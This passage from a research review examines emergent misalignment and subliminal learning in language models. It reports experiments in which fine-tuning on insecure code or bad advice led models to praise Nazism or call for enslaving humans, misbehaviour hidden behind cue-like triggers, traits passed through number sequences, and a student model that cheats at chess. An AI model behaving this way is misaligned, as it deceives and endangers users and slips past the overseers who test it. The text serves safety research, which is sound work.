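The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o, acting as judge, scored the answers for harm and coherence, and the researchers excluded the incoherent ones. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. Some asserted that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or gave blatantly illegal advice. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for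 GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

Three control experiments narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code written for the same 6,000 prompts did not become misaligned. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but they did not show the same broad misbehaviour. Betley and colleagues concluded that the apparent intent behind a reply matters more than its content.

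Form mattered too. The misaligned share rose when the researchers asked for answers as Python strings, even in some models that had seemed unaffected. They also fine-tuned models on number sequences from a model that they had told to be evil, which often included numbers such as 666 and 911. These models misbehaved most when a question had the same opening and closing instructions as the training prompts. (*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that misalignment can spread through number sequences even after researchers remove numbers with such associations.)

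The closer a question is to the training task, the harder it is to tell whether a bad answer shows that misbehaviour has spread. For example, a model asked a question inside a web-programming template might write a line of code that makes a browser display "join my cult". Betley and colleagues note that this could count either as insecure code, which the model had learned to write, or as emergent misalignment.

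### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that one can tell from the original model which prompts will bring out misbehaviour after fine-tuning. They used six open models and four sets of bad examples (insecure code, and bad advice on medicine, finance and extreme sports) in 12 combinations:

1. They ran the training prompts through the model before fine-tuning. For each prompt they recorded the list of numbers in a middle layer at the last token, then averaged these lists to get a centre, μ.
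2. They did the same for 822 new prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chat models. They had kept only prompts that drew a harmful answer from a model told to be evil. If x is the list for a new prompt, its distance from the training data is 1 − cos(x, μ), which is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction.
3. They fine-tuned the model on the bad examples and had it answer the new prompts. GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 0 (benign) to 100 (evil).
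4. They sorted the prompts by distance into groups of up to 20 and compared each group's distance with its average score.

Prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the harmfulness score of its answers averaged −0.73 over the 12 combinations, where −1 would mean that the score always falls as distance grows. For the same models before fine-tuning, it was −0.07.

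Averaging 20 scores per group cancels much of the scatter, which makes the relationship look tighter than it is for single prompts. If prompts scatter independently around a straight line, the ordinary correlation of −0.72 between group averages corresponds to only about −0.22 for single prompts. Distance is therefore a fair guide to which kinds of prompt are risky, but it doesn't reliably predict whether a particular prompt is.

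It also measures more than surface form, since a layer's activity reflects what a prompt is about as well as how it looks. For the three sets of bad advice, the closest prompts tended to be the most open-ended, and an open-ended question leaves more room for a harmful answer. For insecure code, closeness wasn't linked to open-endedness but still correlated with harm, so open-endedness can't explain all of the correlation.

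The judge's scores are rough. On 200 answers, they had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human scores, and Li and colleagues call the judge reliable on this basis. But the Pearson correlation was 0.61, so the two sets of scores share only about 37% of their variance. Random errors would tend to hide a link with distance, while errors that depend on the type of prompt could hide or create one.

Distance also can't predict which training data will make models misbehave. In the main analysis, it depends only on the prompts, which are the same in the insecure-code dataset and the secure-code control. Every new question is therefore equally far from both datasets, but only training on the insecure code makes models misbehave.

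### The same content in another format

Li and colleagues then varied form more directly. They took bad medical advice and a set of unpopular aesthetic preferences, which can also cause emergent misalignment, and rewrote both as programming exercises. For example, they turned a question about the assistant's favourite kind of music into a request for a function that returns the answer (out-of-tune recorder solos). They also rewrote the insecure code as conversational advice.

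Misbehaviour dropped by an average of 52.5% when models were trained on the code versions instead of the conversational ones. The test questions are conversational, so this fits the idea that misbehaviour is more common when a prompt resembles the training data.

But the rewriting sometimes changed the content too. The original insecure code includes a flawed pattern for checking web addresses without comment, but in the conversational version the assistant adds that the flaw is fine and that fixing it would be "unnecessary fussiness". This explicitly misleads a user who wanted a safe check, which might cause more misbehaviour whatever the format. The music example is a cleaner comparison because the answer is the same sentence in both versions.

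Even taken at face value, a drop of about half leaves a good deal of misbehaviour that survived the change of format.

### Random tokens at the end of a question

If form matters this much, a trivial change to a question might also change how the fine-tuned model behaves. Li and colleagues made 200 versions of each of the eight questions by appending one or a few random tokens. They sampled 30 answers to each version and averaged the answers' harm scores.

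They report an "evil spread" of 51.5 to 74.1 points for four models but don't define it. It can't be a standard deviation, which never exceeds 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. It is probably the gap between the highest and lowest of the 200 averages. Some gap would appear even if the tokens had no effect. If single answers vary with a standard deviation of 35 points, an average of 30 answers has a standard deviation of

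35 / √30 ≈ 6.4 points,

and the highest and lowest of 200 such averages typically differ by about 5.5 times that, or 35 points. With the largest possible standard deviation, the gap would be about 50. Chance could thus account for nearly all of the smallest reported spread, but probably not for the largest.

Better evidence that the tokens matter is that Li and colleagues could partly predict their effects. They used the answers that each fine-tuned model had already given to the 822 prompts to fit a direction v in the original model's activity, by minimizing

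average of [(x − μ) · v − harm score]² + α · ‖v‖².

The second term keeps v from fitting noise. They then checked whether (x − μ) · v predicted the effects of random tokens and of paraphrasing the questions. For comparison, they tried distance and other researchers' earlier "misalignment direction". The table gives each predictor's rank correlation with the harm score. If distance were a useful predictor, its correlation would be strongly negative.

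| Fine-tuned model | Change to the question | Distance | Earlier direction | Fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, medical advice | Random tokens | −0.06 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, medical advice | Paraphrase | −0.23 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B, insecure code | Random tokens | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | −0.03 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, insecure code | Random tokens | −0.12 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
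| Qwen3.5 27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

Distance predicted the spread of misbehaviour across different questions, but it hardly predicts it across different versions of the same question. The fitted direction predicts it moderately well, though these correlations also come from grouped averages.

The effect of the tokens therefore isn't pure chance, but it is hard to say what it consists of. A random token may be a real word that changes what the question seems to be about. The measurements of x also average over the original model's own reply, so the direction may partly track how each token changes that reply. Nobody has identified what v measures, so it is a candidate for an alien feature, but it may still be something people could recognize.

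### Misbehaviour that waits for a cue

Bad data that slips into training usually comes mixed with much more good data. This seems to prevent emergent misalignment when the model is tested on ordinary questions. However, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that the misbehaviour can reappear when a question contains cues from the bad examples.

In one experiment, models fine-tuned on insecure code mixed with helpful chat replies answered the eight questions with and without a system prompt that told them to fill in a template and give their answer as a Python string. In another, the training data were recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient whenever the dish was fish, and the questions came in ordinary and seaside versions. The table includes two more experiments with insecure code.

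| Training | Question or cue | Misaligned without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat (GPT-4o) | Python string | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat (GPT-4.1) | Python string | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 20% poisonous fish recipes (GPT-4o) | Bored on a fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| 20% poisonous fish recipes (GPT-4o) | Quick buck in the maritime industry | 0% | 4.3% |
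| 20% poisonous fish recipes (GPT-4o) | Seafood dinner party | 0% | 1.4% |
| Insecure code that the user asked for (GPT-4.1) | Teaching materials | near 0% | 7.1% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat replies (GPT-4o) | Python string | near 0% | 0.41% |

The rate in the first row roughly equals the 20% that Betley and colleagues found after training on insecure code alone. Mixing in good data mostly confined the misbehaviour to a particular kind of prompt, and made it somewhat rarer there. When asked for a Python string, GPT-4o misbehaved 25.0% of the time if 90% of the training mix was insecure code, and 22.3% of the time if 20% was. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell further, from 43.3% to 31.2%. Training on good data afterwards worked much better than mixing it in.

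The Python cue involves more than matching strings, although the model may have been responding to the phrase "COMPLETE CODE HERE", which appeared in both the template and the training prompts. The fish recipes show that a cue can be a topic as well as a format, since text about a fishing trip looks nothing like a recipe. People can easily see all of these cues once someone points them out, as with the cues that Murray and colleagues traced in Tülu 3.

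The result for code that the user had asked for also qualifies one of the original controls, in which the models had seemed unharmed because the test questions didn't mention teaching. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect (0.3%), so the effect may not be general.

A cue can come to control misaligned behaviour even when no good data is mixed into training. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) trained three open models only on bad medical advice, with an instruction in every prompt to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag. The models gave misaligned answers 12.2–22.8% of the time with that instruction and at most 1.0% of the time without it. The separation was weaker for financial advice, where up to 16.25% of answers were misaligned without the instruction.

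Rewording the instruction cut one model's rate from 21.8% to 10.0–11.2%. Saxena takes this as evidence that the model responds to the instruction's meaning rather than its exact wording. But the reworded versions still named both tags, and in a similar test, where the training instruction was to begin with "it looks like a duck", the variants all mentioned a duck. A better test would give the same instruction without any of the distinctive words.

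### Triggers that mean the opposite

Some triggers mean the opposite of the training prompt. They come from work on inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour or makes it seem acceptable, then remove it before deployment. This is meant to keep the model from learning to behave badly by default.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Afterwards, the model gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

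In a second experiment, the training data included 90 personal answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and the added instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When later asked its name, the model almost never answered "Hitler" without a system prompt, but nearly always did with the original one. It also answered "Hitler" in a substantial share of replies when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

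This is hard to explain if the model responds only to what the instruction asks for. The two instructions share most of their words, and the model may have linked the answers to those words or to the topic of characters. But results varied greatly between training runs that differed only in their random starting points. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. With a different inoculation prompt, the effect appeared only when the later prompt was very similar. Dubiński and colleagues present these results as illustrations, not as a reliable pattern.

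Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, asked what makes a prompt an effective trigger. They fine-tuned two Qwen models on bad advice with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, then tried many other system prompts. They tried to predict how much misbehaviour each prompt would bring back from its similarity to the training prompts. They measured this similarity both with a separate program that compares the meanings of texts and by comparing the fine-tuned model's internal activity just before it began to answer.

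Internal similarity predicted the rate better than text similarity did, with rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.77 for the two models, compared with 0.67 and 0.51. In another test, where the models had been trained to answer in capital letters, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.92 for internal similarity and −0.24 and −0.19 for text similarity. An opposite instruction doesn't always act as a trigger. A prompt that forbids capitals doesn't produce them, even though its wording is close to that of a prompt that demands them, which is probably why text similarity failed in this test.

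Some of the prompts, such as "You give bad advice", would bring out bad answers from many models, which may have raised the correlations for misaligned advice. Still, the comparison suggests that people can't reliably identify triggers just by reading the prompts. They would have to know which prompts the model treats as similar.

### Can a little good data undo it?

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on just 120 examples of secure code. Its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. When they instead used 120 examples of correct health advice, a different subject, the rate fell to 0.5%.

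Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, initially saw the same kind of recovery. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. About 40 safe examples were enough to make it behave well, and the second round of risky advice seemed to have no effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice made the model misbehave again.

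They don't explain how length had this effect. Perhaps the model linked long answers with safe advice and short ones with risky advice, so that more training on short, risky answers changed only its short answers. If so, length acted as a cue, much like the Python string.

The study used one model and mostly one subject, so it doesn't overturn the result with GPT-4o. In the GPT-4o experiment, the secure and insecure code answered the same kind of request and probably differed less in length. But a model that no longer misbehaves on eight ordinary questions may still do so when a prompt contains the right cue, as GPT-4o occasionally did after 10,000 good examples.

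### The case for a bad character

The main alternative to explaining the spread by format and similarity is that it follows a concept people already have. Wang and colleagues looked for such a concept inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million entries, trained on the model's activity while it processed ordinary pretraining text. They found the 1,000 entries whose activity rose most after training on bad advice or insecure code had made the model misaligned. They then artificially raised each one in the original GPT-4o to see whether the model would misbehave.

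Of the ten entries with the strongest effect, the strongest responded mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona". Several of the others responded to sarcasm or satirical bad advice. Raising the toxic-persona entry made the original model give misaligned answers, and lowering it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

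Wang and colleagues chose the ten entries for their power to cause and suppress misbehaviour, so that power isn't surprising. The entries also responded to something people readily recognize, which is more informative because the researchers hadn't selected them by what they responded to.

Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, which gave the model no bad examples to copy. They think this was possible because the model already had a representation of bad conduct that training could strengthen. A "bad boy" persona appeared in one reasoning model's chain of thought.

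Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, generalize this idea. In pretraining, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character because it has to predict what they would write. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, training on a reply to a prompt makes the assistant more like a character who would give that reply to that prompt.

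The idea resembles an ordinary update on evidence:

odds of malicious after = odds before × P(y | x, malicious) / P(y | x, careful).

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the assistant has a 1% chance of being malicious and a 99% chance of being careful. A malicious assistant leaves a hidden security hole half the time, and a careful one does so once in a hundred times. One insecure reply then raises the chance of "malicious" from 1% to about 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. If the user asked for insecure code as a teaching example, both kinds of assistant would supply it, so the chance stays at 1%. Real fine-tuning is much slower and messier, but the example shows why the user's request could make such a difference.

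Contrary to Krueger's worry, Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, and so to "look familiar to humans". They think the meaningless strings that can make a model comply with harmful requests exploit bugs that spoil the model's portrayal of the assistant without changing the assistant's character. Similarly, they explain Haiku's false denials of simple sums as a clumsy attempt to portray someone who both says "No" to such questions and knows arithmetic. They are unsure how complete their account is, and say other forces might also shape what an assistant does.

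### One direction or several?

If a single bad character caused every case, models trained on different bad data should have changed internally in similar ways. Soligo and colleagues found this pattern in an earlier study. They calculated the average difference in activity between a fine-tuned model's misaligned and aligned answers. The resulting directions were similar across training sets, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

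Li and colleagues found that the similarity between directions depends on the datasets compared. In the Olmo model, the cosine between the directions for medical and financial advice was 0.77, but it was −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. Removing a medically trained model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%. They don't report the effect of removing a random direction, so it is unclear how much of that increase is specific to the insecure-code direction.

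This counts against a single direction for all emergent misalignment, but less clearly against an explanation based on characters. Wang and colleagues had already found several relevant entries, and the models trained on insecure code differed most from the rest, both in which entries were active and in how they misbehaved. Yet lowering the toxic-persona entry in GPT-4o reduced misbehaviour after training on insecure code as well as on bad advice. The two teams used different models and methods of finding directions, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

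Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models that were only prompted to be evil. Distance had an average correlation with harm of −0.75 in the fine-tuned models and −0.08 in the prompted ones, and they conclude that emergent misalignment isn't a general evil persona. But the prompted correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across four models. In Olmo, the correlation was about as strong after an instruction to be evil (−0.66) as after fine-tuning (−0.65). The comparison counts against a complete switch of character, but a model that misbehaves in 20% of its answers hasn't completely switched anyway.

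### What each account explains

| Finding | Similarity to the training data | A bad character |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code causes no misbehaviour | No, since the prompts are the same | Yes |
| Code that the user asked for causes little | Partly, since ordinary questions lack the cue | Yes |
| Answers sound like a stock villain's | No | Yes |
| Format and topic change the rate | Yes | Only if the character depends on them |
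| Opposite instructions can act as triggers | Partly, through internal similarity | Poorly |
| Random tokens shift the harm score | Not by distance, partly by a fitted direction | No |

The two accounts mostly explain different things, so they can both be true. The character account explains what the misbehaviour looks like and which bad examples cause it, while the similarity account explains which prompts bring it out. Dubiński and colleagues combine them by suggesting that models learn "conditional personas", which appear only when certain cues are present.

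This combination supports only part of Krueger's worry. The misbehaviour is of a familiar kind, and most of the known cues are visible. But whether a model acts as a decent assistant or a villain can depend on a Python template, which no person would treat as a reason to change character. That dependence makes the tendency strange, even if each of its parts is familiar.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) say in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that nobody has yet tested the accounts against each other under the same conditions. They note that measured rates of emergent misalignment depend on the questions, the judge, the score that counts as misaligned and the required answer format. Some apparent differences between training sets may therefore come from prompt sensitivity or differences in scoring. When they measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, they found that models with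 nearly the same overall rate misbehaved in quite different ways.

A direct test could pair one set of prompts with several sets of bad answers, such as malicious sabotage, careless errors and honest mistakes based on outdated facts. The distances would be the same for every set of answers, so any difference in how the models misbehave would have to come from what the answers imply. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with the same answers in another format.

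### Did anyone predict the spread in advance?

Betley and colleagues write that their first findings surprised even researchers in the field, and the persona accounts came afterwards. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) suggests using these accounts for prediction by asking what sort of person would excel at the training task and how that person might behave elsewhere. This advice is sensible but loose, because someone who writes insecure code might be malicious, careless or badly taught, and these people would answer the eight questions very differently.

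Wang and colleagues came closer to an early warning. The toxic-persona entry became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although their tests found no misaligned answers until 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. But they could measure this increase only after fine-tuning. The increase may also have reflected misbehaviour that their tests missed, since Dubiński and colleagues found misaligned answers after training on data with 5% insecure code when they asked for the answers as Python strings.

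Of these measures, researchers can calculate only distance before fine-tuning. The fitted direction requires answers from the fine-tuned model, and Kwon and colleagues measured similarity inside models they had already trained. The published test of distance was still retrospective, because Li and colleagues reported the layer with the highest correlation for each model, which they could identify only after seeing the results. However, many other layers also showed the pattern.

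To make a real forecast, researchers would have to choose the layer first, rank a set of prompts by distance from a new dataset, and publish the ranking before anyone trained on that data. The ranking would predict only where misbehaviour is most likely. Predicting whether there will be any would require another method, perhaps one based on the character that the answers imply.

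## Can a trait be learned from data that looks meaningless to people?

A careful reader can see what is wrong with the insecure code or the bad medical advice. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that a language model can also acquire a trait from data that seem unrelated to it, such as lists of numbers, which they called subliminal learning. Image classifiers learned in a similar way from photographs whose labels looked wrong, but here the language model picks up a tendency, either along with a skill or instead of one.

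### From a love of owls to lists of numbers

The standard experiment has five steps:

1. Researchers give a model, the teacher, a trait. Usually they use a system prompt telling it that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time.
2. They ask the teacher to continue thousands of short number sequences.
3. They throw away every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
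4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining prompts and replies, without the system prompt.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

In one replication, Feng, Springer and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 25,800 sequences from a teacher model told to love cats (*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, 2026). With the most effective training method, the student model named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time. The untrained model names a given animal in only about 5% of answers, averaged over four animals (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, 2026).

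Misalignment can spread through numbers too. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested more complicated traits and included useful controls:

| Teacher's trait | Student's training data | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters accurately | 11,000 answers to ordinary instructions | 44.1% correct | 26.6% after training on the original model's answers |
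| Answers in French if the prompt has a female name | 90,000 number sequences | French in 23.5% of such prompts | 0% with male names |
| Cheats in a chess game it can't otherwise win | 100,000 number sequences | Cheats in 58.3% of games | At most 7.3% after training on numbers from teachers without the trait |

The controls rule out the explanation that training on any set of numbers makes a model cheat. But in the French and chess experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which carry much more information than the numbers alone.

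### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small network for recognizing handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs. They trained the teacher using only the digit outputs. They then trained a student with the same initial parameters to match only the teacher's spare outputs, on images of random noise. The student learned to recognize digits even though its training included no images of them.

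They proved a theorem that helps to explain this. If the teacher and student started from the same parameters, one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, whatever the inputs are (restated in Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*).

A simplified version shows why. Suppose acquiring the trait moved the teacher's parameters by a small amount d. On any input, its output then differs from the student's by about g · d, where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters. To shrink the squared difference, the student's parameters move by

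η · (g · d) · g,

where η is a small positive number. The overlap between this move and the teacher's is

η · (g · d)²,

which can't be negative.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, and the trait moves the teacher's by (0.3, 0.1). On some meaningless input, the output is twice the first parameter minus the second, so the teacher's output rises by 0.5. With η = 0.1, the student moves by (0.1, −0.05). Its second parameter moves away from the teacher's, but its overall distance from the teacher still shrinks from about 0.32 to 0.25. If the student had started with different parameters, the gap between the outputs would mostly reflect other differences, and closing it would not tend to move the student along d.

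Data from such a teacher need not carry the trait, although Egan and colleagues infer that it always will. A student can move closer to its teacher without moving far enough to show the trait, and the overlap can also be zero. The theorem also doesn't directly cover a teacher that gets its trait only from a prompt, because its parameters are identical to the student's. For this case, Hu and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, the system prompt that produced the teacher's replies predicts them better, on average, than any other. Training a student to predict those replies therefore pushes it to behave as if it had the same prompt.

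### A hidden regularity or a private code?

The mislabelled photographs also transmit something that people can't see, but the two cases differ in important ways:

| | Mislabelled photographs | Number sequences |
|---|---|---|
| What a person sees | A cat labelled "deer" | Random-looking numbers |
| Source of the signal | A classifier trained on real photographs | A language model with a trait |
| What the student acquires | The ability to label new photographs | The teacher's trait |
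| Students unlike the teacher | Other network designs also learn | Other base models learn little or nothing |
| Check outside the teacher | The true labels of untouched photographs | None, since no fact makes "owl" the right answer |

A hidden regularity is a pattern that an unrelated learner could find and use. We know the altered photographs contain such patterns because networks of other designs learned from them and then classified real photographs correctly. Only a learner with the key can use a private code, and here the key is a set of parameters. If a teacher model told to love owls writes "087" slightly too often, the cause is the way that model happens to connect words and numbers, not anything about owls.

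The two cases overlap somewhat. The student trained on noise learned a real skill, although the noise contained no information about digits and the student learned only from the teacher's outputs. The image patterns are also partly private, since Li and colleagues found that they rarely carry over between different kinds of training.

Subliminal learning is therefore weak evidence that models discover real patterns people miss. People can't see how the trait is passed on, but the trait itself is usually familiar. A student model that picked up a preference for owls from numbers doesn't need any strange feature to answer "owl" when asked for its favourite animal.

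### Where the signal is

Schrodi and colleagues traced much of the effect to "divergence tokens", the rare places where teachers with different traits would continue a sequence differently. A teacher told to love owls and one told to love cats might agree on all but a few digits. When the researchers left those few out of the training, most of the transfer disappeared. Zur and colleagues had earlier proposed that certain tokens are entangled, so that raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of "087". This would be a kind of interference between overlapping features. However, Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer continued without the entangled tokens.

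Knowing where the signal is doesn't explain how numbers can teach a preference. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that the teacher's prompt acts mostly like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activity. They measured it as

average activity with the trait prompt − average activity with a neutral prompt.

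Adding this vector makes the model mention cats more often and slightly shifts which digits it writes. The filter removes the mentions of cats but leaves the shift in digits. A student model trained on the filtered data can match that shift by learning a similar vector, which also makes the student favour cats.

Removing the vector from the prompted teacher left its numbers transmitting almost none of the preference, while a teacher with no trait prompt produced numbers that transmitted the preference once the vector was added. In the trained student, undoing the change along its own learned vector removed more than half of the effect.

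In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found that adding random noise to the teacher's and student's weights strengthened the transfer by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. This also suggests that the signal depends on accidental details of a model's weights rather than on meaning.

But one vector doesn't explain everything. Dubiński and colleagues taught a teacher to imitate a small, randomly generated network, an arbitrary task that no model could have met before. The student's predictions accounted for 38% of the variation in the right answers, and a steering vector optimized for the task did equally well at 39%. On inputs outside the usual range, however, the student still managed 29% and the vector only 11%. (When the student saw only the teacher's words and not its probabilities, it learned the answer format but not the task.)

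### How brittle is the effect?

Most of these students are trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a correction to each weight matrix rather than changing every weight freely. The correction can act in only a few independent directions, and the number of directions is its rank.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer peaked at middle LoRA ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights, so they called subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA. Feng and colleagues showed that the peak appeared because Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank. When the rate was tuned for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference best. Training all the weights on 25,800 sequences produced only 3% "cat" answers, but training them on 500,000 sequences transferred the preference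 strongly. Repeating a small dataset didn't have the same effect.

So subliminal learning doesn't depend on LoRA. But Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the most transfer, which a developer unaware of the trait wouldn't do. When they instead chose the rate at which students best predicted new sequences from the teacher, students still acquired preferences for cats and dolphins but learned little about owls or dogs at any rank. Feng and colleagues' results also weaken a prediction by Blank and colleagues, who had found that students couldn't learn preferences for frogs or rabbits and that steering vectors for those preferences didn't work either. In the same Qwen model, a rank-1 student learned both preferences with suitable training.

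Nief and colleagues' other finding has held up better and matters more for trained values. They fine-tuned a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher told to love wolves, using a system prompt that said the student was ChatGPT. When tested with that prompt, the student mentioned a wolf in up to 97.9% of its answers about its favourite animal, compared with 0.9% under the usual prompt, which said it was Qwen. In students trained with the usual prompt, switching off the learned changes only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect for the animals tested. The preference is familiar, but it depends on a cue that people would ignore, as does the misbehaviour that appears only when a prompt asks for a Python string.

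### Hidden effects in ordinary text

A teacher doesn't have to write the data. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, produced hidden effects by selecting examples from existing preference data, in which each prompt p comes with a preferred answer r⁺ and a rejected one r⁻. For a system prompt s that describes the trait, they score each example by

[log P(r⁺ | s, p) − log P(r⁻ | s, p)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)].

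The score is positive if the trait prompt makes the model lean further towards the preferred answer. If the preferred answer leads by 2.0 without the prompt and by 2.1 with it, the score is 0.1. The researchers keep the highest-scoring examples and train a student on them without the prompt. In one case, a student answered in Spanish after training on examples selected with a prompt to answer in Spanish, even though the original data contained no Spanish.

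The model learns the trait through the same kind of accumulation that fooled the panda classifier. Suppose each example pushes the model by one unit in a nearly random direction, with a component of just 0.02 towards the trait. Over 10,000 examples, the components towards the trait add up to 200, while the random parts mostly cancel and leave a push of about 100. A person reading any single example would see almost nothing related to the trait. Syla and Li's (2026) lecture notes on this work, also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, add the assumption that different models represent examples in approximately the same way. If so, data selected with one model should affect another, and Aden-Ali and colleagues report that the effects transfer across model families.

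### Students don't always learn the trait they were meant to

In October 2026, Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured what else changes when a student learns from a teacher with a trait. They took 30 traits at a time, such as 30 favourite colours, and filled in a 30-by-30 table. Each entry is the average of

log (probability of an answer after training ÷ its probability before).

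An answer that rises from 1% to 2% scores about 0.69.

Related traits moved together in all 30 set-ups, which covered several models and kinds of data. For example, a teacher told to love emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald" in the student. An answer other than the teacher's own trait gained the most in 678 of 900 cases. The teacher's trait came first in about one case in four, compared with the one in 30 expected by chance among 30 candidates. Someone who tested a student only for the teacher's exact trait could therefore miss a substantial change.

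In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers and tested them with pictures. The students were copies of a Qwen model that processes both text and images. In 53 of 56 students, the internal representations of unrelated pictures shifted towards those of pictures of the teacher's favourite thing. For animals and colours, the average shift was about 5% of the distance between pictures of that thing and pictures of others in its category. The researchers also used students to encode prompts for an image generator. A student whose teacher favoured cats raised the share of cat pictures by 8.9 percentage points for one prompt, but colours and art styles barely changed.

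They also trained students on numbers from teachers told to hate cats. Those students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. Apparently the students had learned that cats were important but not whether to like them. The result varied by trait, since students of a teacher that hated crimson rarely named it as their favourite. Still, the cat result is a reason not to read every subliminal effect as the transfer of a value, because a student might learn to focus on the same subject as its teacher but take the opposite attitude to it.

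### Does it work between unrelated models?

Number sequences transmit a trait only weakly between different model families. In the original study, a preference for owls didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Feng and colleagues later trained a Llama model on a million sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Llama student named the cat in a few percent of answers, compared with none of 1,000 for a Llama not trained on the sequences. A Qwen student trained on the same data did so in 57–80%. A better control for the Llama student would be a Llama trained on numbers from a Qwen model without the preference. Schrodi and colleagues also report some transfer between Gemma and Qwen.

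Text carries traits between model families more easily, perhaps because it isn't really meaningless. Draganov and colleagues had a teacher model with a hidden preference, such as a preference for Catholicism, answer ordinary instructions, then removed every answer that a judge model connected with that preference. Students from other families still acquired it. Feng and colleagues found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one in 200 of the remaining answers. When they regenerated the data and filtered it with a different judge, students named Catholicism about half as often. So part of the signal was a faint meaning that a careful reader could notice. It is less clear how much of the transfer from selected preference data has the same explanation.

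Some transfer occurs between separately trained models, but there is no good evidence that a meaningless pattern can carry a trait strongly from one to another. Requiring a shared base model is not very restrictive in practice, though, because a developer may well train a model on text from another version of it.

### What can people learn by inspecting the data?

Reading examples one at a time isn't enough to rule out a hidden trait. Even a perfect description of the data wouldn't be enough to predict what a model will learn, because the same 25,800 sequences produced a strong preference for cats with one training method and almost none with another.

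But the signal is in the data, and a program can sometimes find it. Hu and colleagues built one to search for the system prompt that best explains a dataset. It first finds a string of artificial tokens that helps the model predict the data, then has the model put that string into words, and keeps the sentences that predict the data best. In 18 of 20 attempts on number sequences, the resulting prompt named the right animal. The prompt sometimes named the trait even when an ordinary student hadn't acquired it, and some of those datasets did transmit the trait when the training method changed.

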